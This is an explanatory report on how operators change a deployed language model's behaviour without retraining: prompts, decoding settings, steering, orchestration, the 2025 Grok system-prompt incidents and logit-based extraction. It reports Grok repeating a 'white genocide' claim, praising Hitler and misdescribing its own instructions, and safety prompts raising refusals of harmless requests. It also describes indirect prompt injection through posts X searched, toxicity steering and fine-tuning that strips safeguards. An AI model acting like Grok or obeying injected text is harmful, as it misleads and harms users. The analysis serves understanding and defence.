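# Changing a deployed language model's behaviour without retraining: what operators can reach, and what closed APIs allow

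## Which parts of a deployed language model can be changed, and by whom

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses for this computation. Training is slow and expensive, so a company that wants a model to behave differently in its own product can seldom repeat it. The company can still change the instructions and documents the model reads, the way the software picks each word, sometimes the computation inside the network, and the program that decides what happens to the answer.

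A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, holds a model's weights and serves the model. An operator builds a product on the model and is responsible for the model's behaviour in that product. A wrapper is anything the operator places around the model without retraining it, such as prompts, filters, tools or program logic. The provider of a closed API model keeps the weights, and operators can reach the model only by sending requests through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

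### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant whether she can return a kettle she bought in May. The shop's program adds other text to her question before sending it to the model. It puts a system prompt first, which contains instructions for the model ("Answer questions about orders. Do not promise refunds."). It then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, a passage that a search step has fetched from the returns policy, and perhaps the customer's record from the order database. All this text, including her question, is the context layer. The model's answer depends only on this text and on what training left in the weights.

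A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, a second step transforms every position separately, and the block adds the results to the vectors it received. The vectors computed along the way are called activations and form the representation layer. The matrices that the network multiplies these vectors by belong to the weight layer. The network uses the same matrices to compute new activations for each request.

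After the last block, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the decoding layer picks either the most probable token or one sampled according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so the decoding layer runs once for every token in the answer.

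Then the shop's program, called the orchestration layer, takes over again. It may show the answer, filter it first, or discard it. If the model has produced a structured request to use a tool, such as one to open a refund, the program carries out the request or blocks it. The program also selects which model to call and which tools to offer at the start.

The customer sees only the system's outputs. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Camargo (2026) describes a deployed system as a function of eight ingredients, including the base weights, hidden system instructions, retrieved text, interventions on activations and the sampling settings. He argues that outputs alone cannot show which ingredient produced a given behaviour. His list ends at the sampler, but a good part of what an operator controls comes after sampling.

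### How long a change lasts

An instruction in the context layer applies to one request and does not change the weights. It seems permanent only because the operator's program resends it with every request, which adds input tokens each time. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety prompt with a policy statement and two worked examples raised the average input to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, from 86 tokens to 896. The operator can also withdraw the instruction at once. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, counts this flexibility as a danger, since whoever controls a system prompt or a filter can change it without retraining as soon as they come under scrutiny.

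Decoding settings also apply request by request, unless someone builds them into the serving software. The same is true of changes to activations, which Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) call "ephemeral" in describing *AI Steerability 360*, an IBM toolkit for controlling open-weight models. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Even a saved vector has an effect only while the serving program adds it. In EasySteer, an extension of the serving engine vLLM by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), each request can carry a configuration that sets which vectors to apply and how strongly. One server can therefore steer one request and not the next without changing the weights.

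A change to a model's weights lasts until someone changes them again. If a provider changes the copy it serves, the change affects every customer of that copy from their next request. A developer that has released its weights cannot update every copy this way, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out in a survey of open-weight AI, released weights cannot be recalled.

Orchestration code also persists, but it applies only to requests that pass through the operator's program, and to all of them. If the shop forbids automatic refunds in its own code, that rule doesn't affect the same model in somebody else's product.

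### Shifted probabilities and impossible outcomes

Some changes make an outcome less likely, while others rule it out. Camargo formally distinguishes hard suppression, which sets the probability of a prohibited token to exactly zero, from steering, which makes one framing more likely and a competing one less likely but leaves both possible.

Changes at the context, representation and weight layers can shift a token's probability but can't reduce it to zero. Softmax exponentiates each logit, and the result is above zero for any finite logit, so every token keeps some probability before the decoding step, whatever an operator does to the prompt, activations or weights. The shift may be so large that nobody sees an unwanted answer in ordinary use, but the answer may not be as rare on the unusual inputs an attacker looks for.

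Si and colleagues put the standard Llama 2 system prompt in front of another model, Mistral 7B. Its refusal rate for harmful requests from the HarmBench test set rose from 67.5% to 90%, and its refusal rate for harmless requests on a second test rose from 9% to 23%. The prompt made the model more likely to refuse requests in general, but the model still did not refuse a tenth of the harmful ones.

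An instruction in the context acts through the model's activations, and it may change them only slightly. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared kinds of system prompt in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Prompts that set a persona or a format deeply restructured the intermediate activations, whereas safety prompts barely did, even though a simple classifier could detect the prompt at every depth of the network. Deeper restructuring tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). This finding is slightly at odds with the jump in refusals on Mistral. The two results are compatible if a model that training has already prepared to refuse needs only a small change in its activations to do so, but that change may then be easy to undo.

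At the decoding layer, software can exclude a token completely by setting its logit to minus infinity. The model can still express the same meaning in other words, so an assistant barred from writing "refund" can still offer a customer her money back. Limiting the whole output to a fixed format or a short list of permitted answers is far stricter, because it excludes everything else.

The orchestration layer can make an action impossible. If no code connects the model to the payment system, nothing the model writes can move money. A filter on the finished answer is weaker because it blocks only what it detects. If the filter is itself a statistical classifier, it can miss some unwanted answers, so it makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

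### Who can reach which layer

*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), treats access as a gradient from tightly restricted models to fully released weights. *Beyond the Binary* rejects the split between open and closed models, often used in public argument, as too coarse. Five tiers are enough to describe who can change what. The user of a chat application types messages into a finished product. A customer with API access sends requests from its own program. A customer with hosted fine-tuning can also have the provider train the model on the customer's examples, but the provider keeps the resulting weights. A company with open weights runs its own copy of the model. The provider runs the copy that others use.

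| Access tier | Context | Decoding | Representation | Weights | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Own messages | None | None | None | None |
| API | All text the operator sends | Settings the provider offers | None | None | Operator's own program |
| Hosted fine-tuning | As with API | As with API | None | Indirectly, through examples | As with API |
| Open weights | Full | Full | Full | Full, on own copy | Full |
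| Provider | Full, including text placed ahead of the operator's | Full | Full | Full, on the served copy | Serving software, but not the operator's program |

The tiers describe the access a company has in practice, which may differ from what a model's licence allows. An operator that rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm has only API access, unless the host offers more. The provider can refuse a request or alter an answer, but it does not control the shop's code for deciding whether to refund a customer.

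### Where the layers come from

Researchers classify methods for changing a deployed model's behaviour in several ways, differing mostly over where to place decoding and the steps after it. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and sorted the methods by whether they act at the input level, the internal level (activations and weights) or the output level (choosing tokens and rewriting finished drafts). *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) uses prompt, activation and weight levels instead, and places controlled decoding under prompts. It fits only loosely there, since one of the paper's examples, PPLM, which uses a small classifier to nudge activations while the model writes, appears under both prompts and activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses only two levels,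 because it treats examples in the prompt and changes to activations as two routes to the same control.

Miehling and colleagues treat decoding as a separate category of control. If the model is written as a probability distribution p with weights θ and input x, an input control changes x, a structural control changes θ, a state control changes the activations while the network computes, and an output control changes how the software draws text from p. This is the cleanest of the schemes, and four of the five layers here match its categories.

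The fifth layer, orchestration, is missing from all of these, and the omission matters most to operators without access to the weights. Si and colleagues advise that anyone with black-box access is "restricted to input-level methods", since their output-level methods need the logits. This is true of the decoding methods they tested, but an operator can read a finished answer, send it back for revision, or withhold it without the logits. Their survey includes such a check, in which a verifier labels the model's draft reply safe or harmful, but they classify it as an input-level method.

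*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment from the operator's side, as a stack of system prompts, tool routing, filters and refusal logic between the model and its users. It calls control through this stack "wrapper-level control", a term it uses critically and applies to the context and orchestration layers together.

### The objection to stacked wrappers

Rauba and colleagues start from least privilege, the security principle that each request should get only the access it needs. They argue that a wrapper restricts the model's output but leaves the ability in the model. If an unwanted behaviour has probability p on one draw from the model, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand draws is 63%. The arithmetic is correct, but p here describes the model without its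 wrapper. A customer of the shop draws from the wrapped system, where an unwanted answer counts only if it also gets past the filter, so a good filter can make p much smaller. Rauba and colleagues add that attackers struggle to find prompts with an appreciable p, and that providers patch the ones that work.

They also object to stacking wrappers, which operators add one at a time as new risks, user groups and policies turn up. Each wrapper may be sensible alone, but adding or tightening one can change behaviour in "non-monotone and hard-to-predict ways", and no scale exists for comparing how much capability different configurations grant. For instance, a stricter prompt might make the model phrase its answers in a way that the output filter handles badly. The operator then has to retune the whole stack by hand.

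Rauba and colleagues argue this point without testing it, but Si and colleagues ran something close to a test. On Llama 2 7B, they tried eight combinations, each with one input-level, one internal-level and one output-level method. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The worst combination joined a system prompt, an edit to activations meant to reduce bias, and a decoding method that compares logits from different depths of the network. Accuracy on a bias test was 46% for the unmodified model and between 42% and 48% with any one of these methods, but it fell to 9.5% with all three. The success rate of one automated attack rose from 1% to 71%, but much of that apparent harm may be gibberish, because the study counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success and this combination had also driven the score for general answer quality to the bottom of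 its scale.

Combining methods can also work better than using any of them alone. Another of the eight combinations raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 31.5% to 41.4%, although none of its three methods exceeded 35% alone. Miehling and colleagues found a similar gain on a 1.5-billion-parameter model when they paired a method that strengthens attention to the instruction with a search over possible continuations. They, too, say that each method's contribution is poorly understood, largely because the methods interact in non-linear ways. The evidence that combining methods has unpredictable effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. All of this evidence comes from small models and from combinations that include at least one method unavailable to operators of closed API models, so how far it applies to combinations of prompts and filters is unknown.

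Rauba and colleagues propose splitting selected weight matrices into ordered components and using a controller to set how many of them the model can use for each request. The stored weights stay the same but the effective weights vary with the request, so the change is neither clearly lasting nor clearly temporary. The method requires access to the weights and a round of fine-tuning beforehand. It may also fail against a determined user. Rauba and colleagues write in one part of the paper that repeated querying cannot recover a suppressed capability, but they acknowledge in the impact statement that adaptive prompting might.

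### What counts as retraining

Si and colleagues call a method "training-free" if it uses no gradients, the calculations training uses to adjust a network step by step towards better results on examples. Prompting qualifies, as do direct edits that compute a new weight matrix by formula and write it over the old one. Fine-tuning does not, even in light forms such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

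The rule is clear, but it also excludes methods that few people would call retraining. Some of the steering vectors in EasySteer come from gradient-based optimisation, and Alpay and Alpay describe prompts made of trained vectors instead of words. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Operators can more usefully ask whether the model itself goes through a training run. By that test, direct weight edits still count as "without retraining", and so do learned vectors and learned prompts.

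Light fine-tuning is a borderline case of changing a model without retraining. It is training by any technical definition, but Alpay and Alpay group LoRA with direct editing as a way to adjust weights. The definition mattered less commercially, because providers sold fine-tuning to operators as customisation. The operator supplied examples and received a model that behaved differently, without running any training or holding the weights. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the original developer built in. *Beyond the Binary* raises this risk for open-weight models, where there is no provider to inspect the examples.

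## Instructions in the context: the changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

An operator can edit a system prompt without training the model, and the edit takes effect on the next request. Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how large that effect can be. Grok answers users in its own app and also replies publicly on the social network X, under the account @grok, when a user mentions it in a post. xAI was both provider and operator and could have changed the model's weights, but it traced both incidents to text that its own software had added to the model's context.

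### May 2025: one instruction, many unrelated questions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the @grok bot's prompt. xAI later called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that for a few hours that day, Grok kept repeating the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Newsday (2025) describes similar replies to questions about video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers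 normally vary.

CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts (NBC DFW, 2025), so it did not depend on one user's conversation. By Thursday the replies had disappeared from X, and Grok had apparently stopped posting new ones.

xAI never published the inserted text. Grok itself offered a version when users asked, in which the prompt required it to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even when the question was unrelated. That would fit what it wrote, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a news analysis, warns that a language model is an unreliable witness to its own instructions. Grok's story also changed within a day. On Wednesday it wrote that it appeared to have had instructions to address the topic, and on Thursday morning that nobody had programmed it to endorse harmful ideologies.

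xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also announced round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers. The review process had already failed once. In February, Newsday adds, an employee had inserted an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump without asking anyone for confirmation.

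### July 2025: eleven leftover lines

xAI revised the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The new version instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, a line Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

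A separate change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to code upstream of the bot added deprecated instructions to its input, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the whole statement, lists eleven of the instructions. Most are ordinary style rules, such as replying in the language of the post, leaving out links and making clear when it is guessing. Others required Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for outspoken and unconcerned with approval) and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

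On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reported that in one reply Grok pointed out a user's Jewish surname and wrote that Hitler would have "crushed" the view it attributed to the user. Grok also threatened the Turkish president in verse. xAI removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. xAI said that other services using its models were unaffected.

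To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Most reviewers would probably approve those two, which produce friendly replies in a friendly thread, but in a thread full of antisemitic posts they led Grok to write antisemitic replies. xAI deleted the appended instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the worst answers, and published a new system prompt.

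xAI ran these tests itself, and outsiders could not repeat them at the time because they had the wrong text. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who collects his notes on xAI in a weblog, had guessed on 10 July that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness were responsible. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, and Willison found that the one about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public record could differ from what the bot was reading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) nevertheless credited xAI that November with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, whereas Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory publishing the prompts of its chat systems.

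### The same questions under different prompts

The New York Times tried to measure how far the edits had moved Grok's politics by sending it 41 questions from an ideology survey through its API, under the system prompts xAI had used on various dates. The survey was by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes Grok's responses when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

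By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), they had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The published lines contained no instruction to move left on abortion, so a prompt that changes many answers at once evidently changes some in directions its author didn't want.

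The comparison isolates the prompt's effect only if the same model answered under every version of the prompt, and Grok 4 came out on 9 July, in the middle of this period. The prompt is still the likelier cause, because the newspaper also found that a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

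### How an instruction reaches the answer

An instruction affects an answer through the network's attention steps. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the value vectors using those weights. The words "Do not promise refunds" stay in the shop assistant's context while it writes, so a position where "refund" might come next can give them a large weight.

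Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this effect by running the same answer through a network with and without a preceding instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering vector shifts them by the same amount at every token.

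An instruction shares the model's attention with everything else in the context, because the attention weights add up to one. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 5% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.5% in one of 10,000. Real attention is far from even, and training can teach a model to attend to instructions much earlier in the context, but the computation does not reserve a share for them.

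Attention lets an instruction affect the model's output, but the model needs further training to follow it reliably. A network trained only to continue text may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. Providers therefore train it on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, in a template that marks which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. They also train it on examples where these sources conflict, so that it learns to prefer answers that follow the higher-ranking source. This ranking is known as the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's scheme, the provider's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions (called developer messages in its API), then the user's. Text inside a web page or a tool result has no authority of its own. The shop's assistant should reply in Spanish if a customer asks, because no rule forbids it, but it should not ignore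 the rule on refunds at a customer's request.

This ranking is a learned tendency and offers much less protection than an operating system's permissions. All the messages enter the network as one sequence of tokens, and the same attention step processes the operator's rule and the stranger's web page. The markers between messages help the model tell the sources apart, but they don't stop the web page from influencing the model's output.

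The hierarchy also doesn't help when the high-ranking instruction is itself the problem. In July, the posts in a thread should have had little authority over Grok, but the system prompt contained an instruction to reflect their tone and context. A model that ranked its sources perfectly might still have imitated the posts because of that instruction.

### Examples and retrieved documents

An operator can also demonstrate the behaviour it wants with a few-shot prompt, which gives the model worked examples to follow. The shop might include two earlier questions about late returns with the replies its staff approved, which show the model the length, tone and policy it should use.

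Several of the safety methods that Si and colleagues reviewed work this way. One puts pairs of harmful requests and refusals ahead of the user's message. Another, SAGE, instructs the model to classify a request as safe or unsafe before answering, because models sometimes correctly classify a request as unsafe but comply anyway. In their tests on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, methods that changed only the input tended to reduce unsafe answers, but they could worsen truthfulness and bias and led to more refusals of harmless requests.

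Earlier turns of a conversation can act as examples even if nobody meant them to. xAI found that the July instructions reinforced any leanings users had already triggered in a thread, including hate speech. Each hateful reply then became part of the context for Grok's next reply.

Retrieved documents mainly change the facts the model has to work with. If the shop shortened its returns period yesterday, a search step can add the new policy to the context of a model whose training ended a year ago. The quality of the answer then depends on what the search finds. *No Grok No*, a commentary on the July events, suggests that one partisan answer about the Democrats and economic growth came from the few sources Grok had retrieved, and perhaps not from the prompt at all. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a similar answer, which cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the expert he interviewed attributed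 the rightward tilt to the new instructions. We cannot tell from the published answers alone which explanation is right.

Grok 4 provided a clearer example a week later. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. When they asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. Willison reports that xAI fixed both problems by adding text to the system prompt. One new line told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because users could still persuade Grok to search.

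### Where instructions give way

A user can ask for something the system prompt forbids. Musk first explained the July posts by saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a failure to follow higher-ranking rules. xAI later moved most of the blame to the appended lines. The two explanations are compatible, because a system prompt that encourages engagement makes Grok less likely to refuse a provocative user.

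Rules also interfere with one another as a prompt grows. xAI wrote that Grok ignored its "core values in certain circumstances" in order to be engaging, so two sets of instructions conflicted, and which one prevailed could vary from reply to reply. Such conflicts are hard to find by testing. Removing eleven lines one at a time takes eleven tests, but eleven lines have 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations, each of which would need testing in many kinds of conversation. Even when rules don't conflict, adding more makes it more likely that a reply will break one. If a model follows each of ten rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all ten in only about 90% of replies.

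Hostile text is harder to handle because its author is trying to defeat the rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will later read. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X in ornamental Unicode characters, together with an invented keyword. Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts whenever it answered, so anyone who used the keyword received a haiku advertising Stelzer's product. Stelzer needed only an X account to do this, not access to xAI's systems. Willison had noted in December 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could use these details to target particular users, for instance by changing the name of a city only for readers in the United States.

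These demonstrations show that the attacks work, but not how often they would succeed against a current model. Providers have since trained models to resist injected instructions, and operators can limit the damage with program logic around the model. A better-trained model will follow fewer hidden instructions, but it must still read a document to use it, so any instructions hidden there still enter its context.

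### A rule kept in 99% of turns

If the shop's assistant follows the refund rule in 99% of its turns, and turns are independent, the chance that it follows the rule throughout a conversation of n turns is 0.99^n. This chance falls below 50% at the 69th turn and is about 37% for 100 turns. To have a 99% chance of following the rule for all 100 turns, the assistant would have to follow it in about 99.99% of turns, a hundredfold reduction in failures.

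Turns in a real conversation are not independent. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so one improper promise of a refund makes another more likely. The July threads illustrate this on a much nastier subject. A customer who has found a wording that works will also use it again. Conversations also differ from the start. Suppose that in nine out of ten, the customer never challenges the rule and it never fails, while in the tenth the customer is persistent and the rule fails in 10% of turns. The rule still holds in 99% of turns on average, but now about 90% of 100-turn conversations contain no failure, and nearly every persistent customer eventually gets the model to break the rule.

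The true survival rate may also be well below 37% if the shop measured its 99% on short test conversations and adherence declines as the context fills up. The shop needs to test whole conversations, and test the difficult ones separately.

A faulty prompt also affects many customers at once, because the same prompt goes out with every request. The July update affected everyone who addressed @grok during those 16 hours. An operator learns little about its product from thorough tests of one prompt if it then deploys a different one.

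### What a prompt can change and what it leaves in the model

A prompt can give a model a new task, a different tone, current facts and a list of rules, and the Grok cases show that a few lines can change public answers within hours. How much the answers change depends on the underlying model. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the July posts on a prompt because a small edit could not push other companies' models that far. Bicking offered no test of this, but xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model is hard to accept in full. The appended lines contained no praise of Hitler, so the praise had to come from the model's training, and a model with more thorough safety training might have refused.

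On 12 July, Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model (reproduced in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). He was promoting the next model at the time, so the post is weak evidence about the cause, but it correctly describes the limit of a system prompt. A learned behaviour can become rarer while an instruction against it stays in the context, but it remains in the weights, so the shop's assistant can still promise a refund despite its rule.

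## Sampling and token probabilities: controls removed from closed APIs

The shop's model gives the words of a refund promise some probability each time it picks a token, however strict the system prompt is. An operator can change that probability at the decoding layer without relying on the model to follow an instruction. OpenAI's early APIs gave operators several settings for this, but by November 2026, Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted very few of them.

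### Temperature, top-p and logit bias

In the softmax function, most serving software divides every logit by a temperature T before taking the exponential:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model had only three tokens to choose from, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the gaps between the logits double, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the model's choices vary more. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, and when T is set to zero, serving software usually picks that token every time.

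Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens from the draw. AWS's *Request and Response* describes how this works for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. The software ranks the tokens by probability and cuts off the list once the running total reaches the chosen value. With top-p at 0.9, the first two tokens in the example reach 0.91, so the third drops out and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Both settings give the excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero, but the operator doesn't choose which tokens these are, so a refund promise drops out only where the model already gave it a low probability.

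Logit bias lets the operator choose which tokens to make more or less likely, by adding a number to a token's logit before the softmax. A bias of −5 on the first token in the example lowers its logit from 2 to −3 and its probability from 0.67 to about 0.01, while the other two tokens' probabilities rise to 0.72 and 0.27. OpenAI accepted values from −100 to 100, and −100 effectively bans a token.

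### What operators could do with them

An operator can use a strong negative bias to keep a string, such as a competitor's name or a slur, out of the answer. Finding every token that could produce the string is hard because tokenisers often have separate tokens for a word with a capital letter or a space in front, and the model can also assemble the word from fragments. Banning those fragments would interfere with every other word that contains them. Operators usually do better to search the finished answer in their own program and withhold it if the string appears, although the customer has to wait until the check has finished.

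Log probabilities are harder to replace. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, about −0.4 for a probability of 0.67 and −2.4 for 0.09. The log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer add up to the log probability of the whole answer. If the shop asks the model whether a return falls within its policy and tells it to reply only "yes" or "no", the log probability of the reply shows how strongly the model favoured it. The shop could then send a case to a member of staff whenever the reply's probability is below 90%.

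A token's probability measures the model's confidence in that token, which is not always its confidence in a fact. If the model could phrase the same answer in five ways, each phrasing gets only part of the probability. In a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word also depends on the reasoning it has written, which could differ on another run.

Without log probabilities, the operator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 runs and a true rate of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points and costs 100 times as much as one request. Rare failures take more runs to find. A failure that happens once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If a single token determines whether the failure occurs, and the API returns that token's log probability, one request is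 enough to find the failure's probability.

Temperature has been most useful for testing. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time, so a tester who edits a system prompt can attribute a changed answer to the edit. Answers can still vary, because small rounding differences on shared hardware can decide between two almost equally probable tokens. Testing at temperature zero can also hide failures. The third token in the example has a 9% chance of appearing at T = 1 and never appears at T = 0, so if it began a refund promise, the shop would pass its own test and then break its rule with about one customer in eleven. A tester who cannot set the temperature has to run each test repeatedly and report a failure rate. The repeated runs cost more, but the failure rate reflects how the product behaves for customers.

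Grammar-constrained output goes further than any of these. The operator supplies a grammar or schema that formally describes the permitted output. At every step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Microsoft's guide to reasoning models on Azure shows a short grammar for GPT-5 that permits one question ending in a question mark, a line break, and one answer ending in an exclamation mark, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The sample task is to find the area of a circle whose radius is the number of times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The grammar ensures that the answer ends in an exclamation mark, but "It is 12!" would also satisfy it, although the correct answer is about 28.3.

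### Steering style through the logits

An, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much an operator can achieve with bias alone if it can change the bias at every step, in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. Their method, SWAI, starts from labelled texts, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers of English. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's odds of appearing in the target class and its odds in the other classes. It then divides the result by an estimate of the standard error, so that a token which occurs only twice cannot get a high score by luck. This produces a fixed table with one score per token.

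At each step, the software takes the 100 most probable next tokens, selects the half with the highest scores for the target class, and adds 1.5 to their logits. Because e^1.5 is about 4.5, each selected token becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest. In the three-token example, adding 1.5 to the middle token's logit alone would raise its probability from 0.24 to 0.59. Tokens outside the top 100 get no bias, so words typical of easy texts don't appear where they would make no sense.

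The researchers ran this on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and used GPT-4o at temperature zero as the judge.

| Task | Model | Prompt alone | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The figures show how often the judge recognised the intended style. On reading level, the larger model scored only 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, which was worse than with 1.5. Biases of 2.0 and 2.5 also did worse than 1.5, because they began to push in words that didn't fit. The table of scores mattered more than the size of the bias. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points, and using the table for advanced texts to produce elementary ones lowered it from 91.7%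 to 9.5%.

The comparison probably understates how well prompting works, because both models were base versions without instruction training. Prompting scored 37% on a task with three classes, barely better than guessing, and would probably do much better with a model trained to follow instructions. Three human annotators also recognised the intended level less often than GPT-4o did, in 63% to 78% of cases depending on the level. On politeness, the larger model's text became less fluent by the usual measure, perplexity, which rose from 18.6 to 25.9. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability.

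The method works equally well for harmful purposes. When the target was toxic text, prompting alone produced it 0.5% of the time and SWAI 38.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that an abuser would need only access to the output logits, not training or a second model.

SWAI reads the model's scores at every step and changes them before a token is drawn, which operators of closed API models cannot do. An API's logit bias normally stays fixed for a whole request, and it also raises tokens' scores where those tokens are implausible. Operators could at best have approximated SWAI on the early GPT models, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it in full.

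### What logits reveal about a closed model

OpenAI's API for GPT-3 accepted logit biases and returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position. The chat API that followed in 2023 did not return log probabilities until the end of that year. A few months later, two groups of researchers showed that log probabilities reveal information about the model itself.

The reason is the network's last step, which multiplies the vector h left after the final block by an output matrix W to get the logits, z = Wh. The vector has d numbers, where d is typically a few thousand, and W has one row for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every list of logits the model can produce is therefore a combination of the d columns of W, so no more than d of these lists can be linearly independent, however many prompts somebody tries. This maximum is the rank of W.

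In a toy model with three tokens and d = 1, where the only column of W is (2, 1, 0), every prompt gives logits that are a multiple of that column, such as (4, 2, 0) or (−1, −0.5, 0). An observer who sees enough of these logit lists can tell that d is 1. In a real model, d is a clue to the model's size, which providers often keep secret. The set of possible logit lists also works as a fingerprint, because it differs between models and changes when the provider alters the output matrix.

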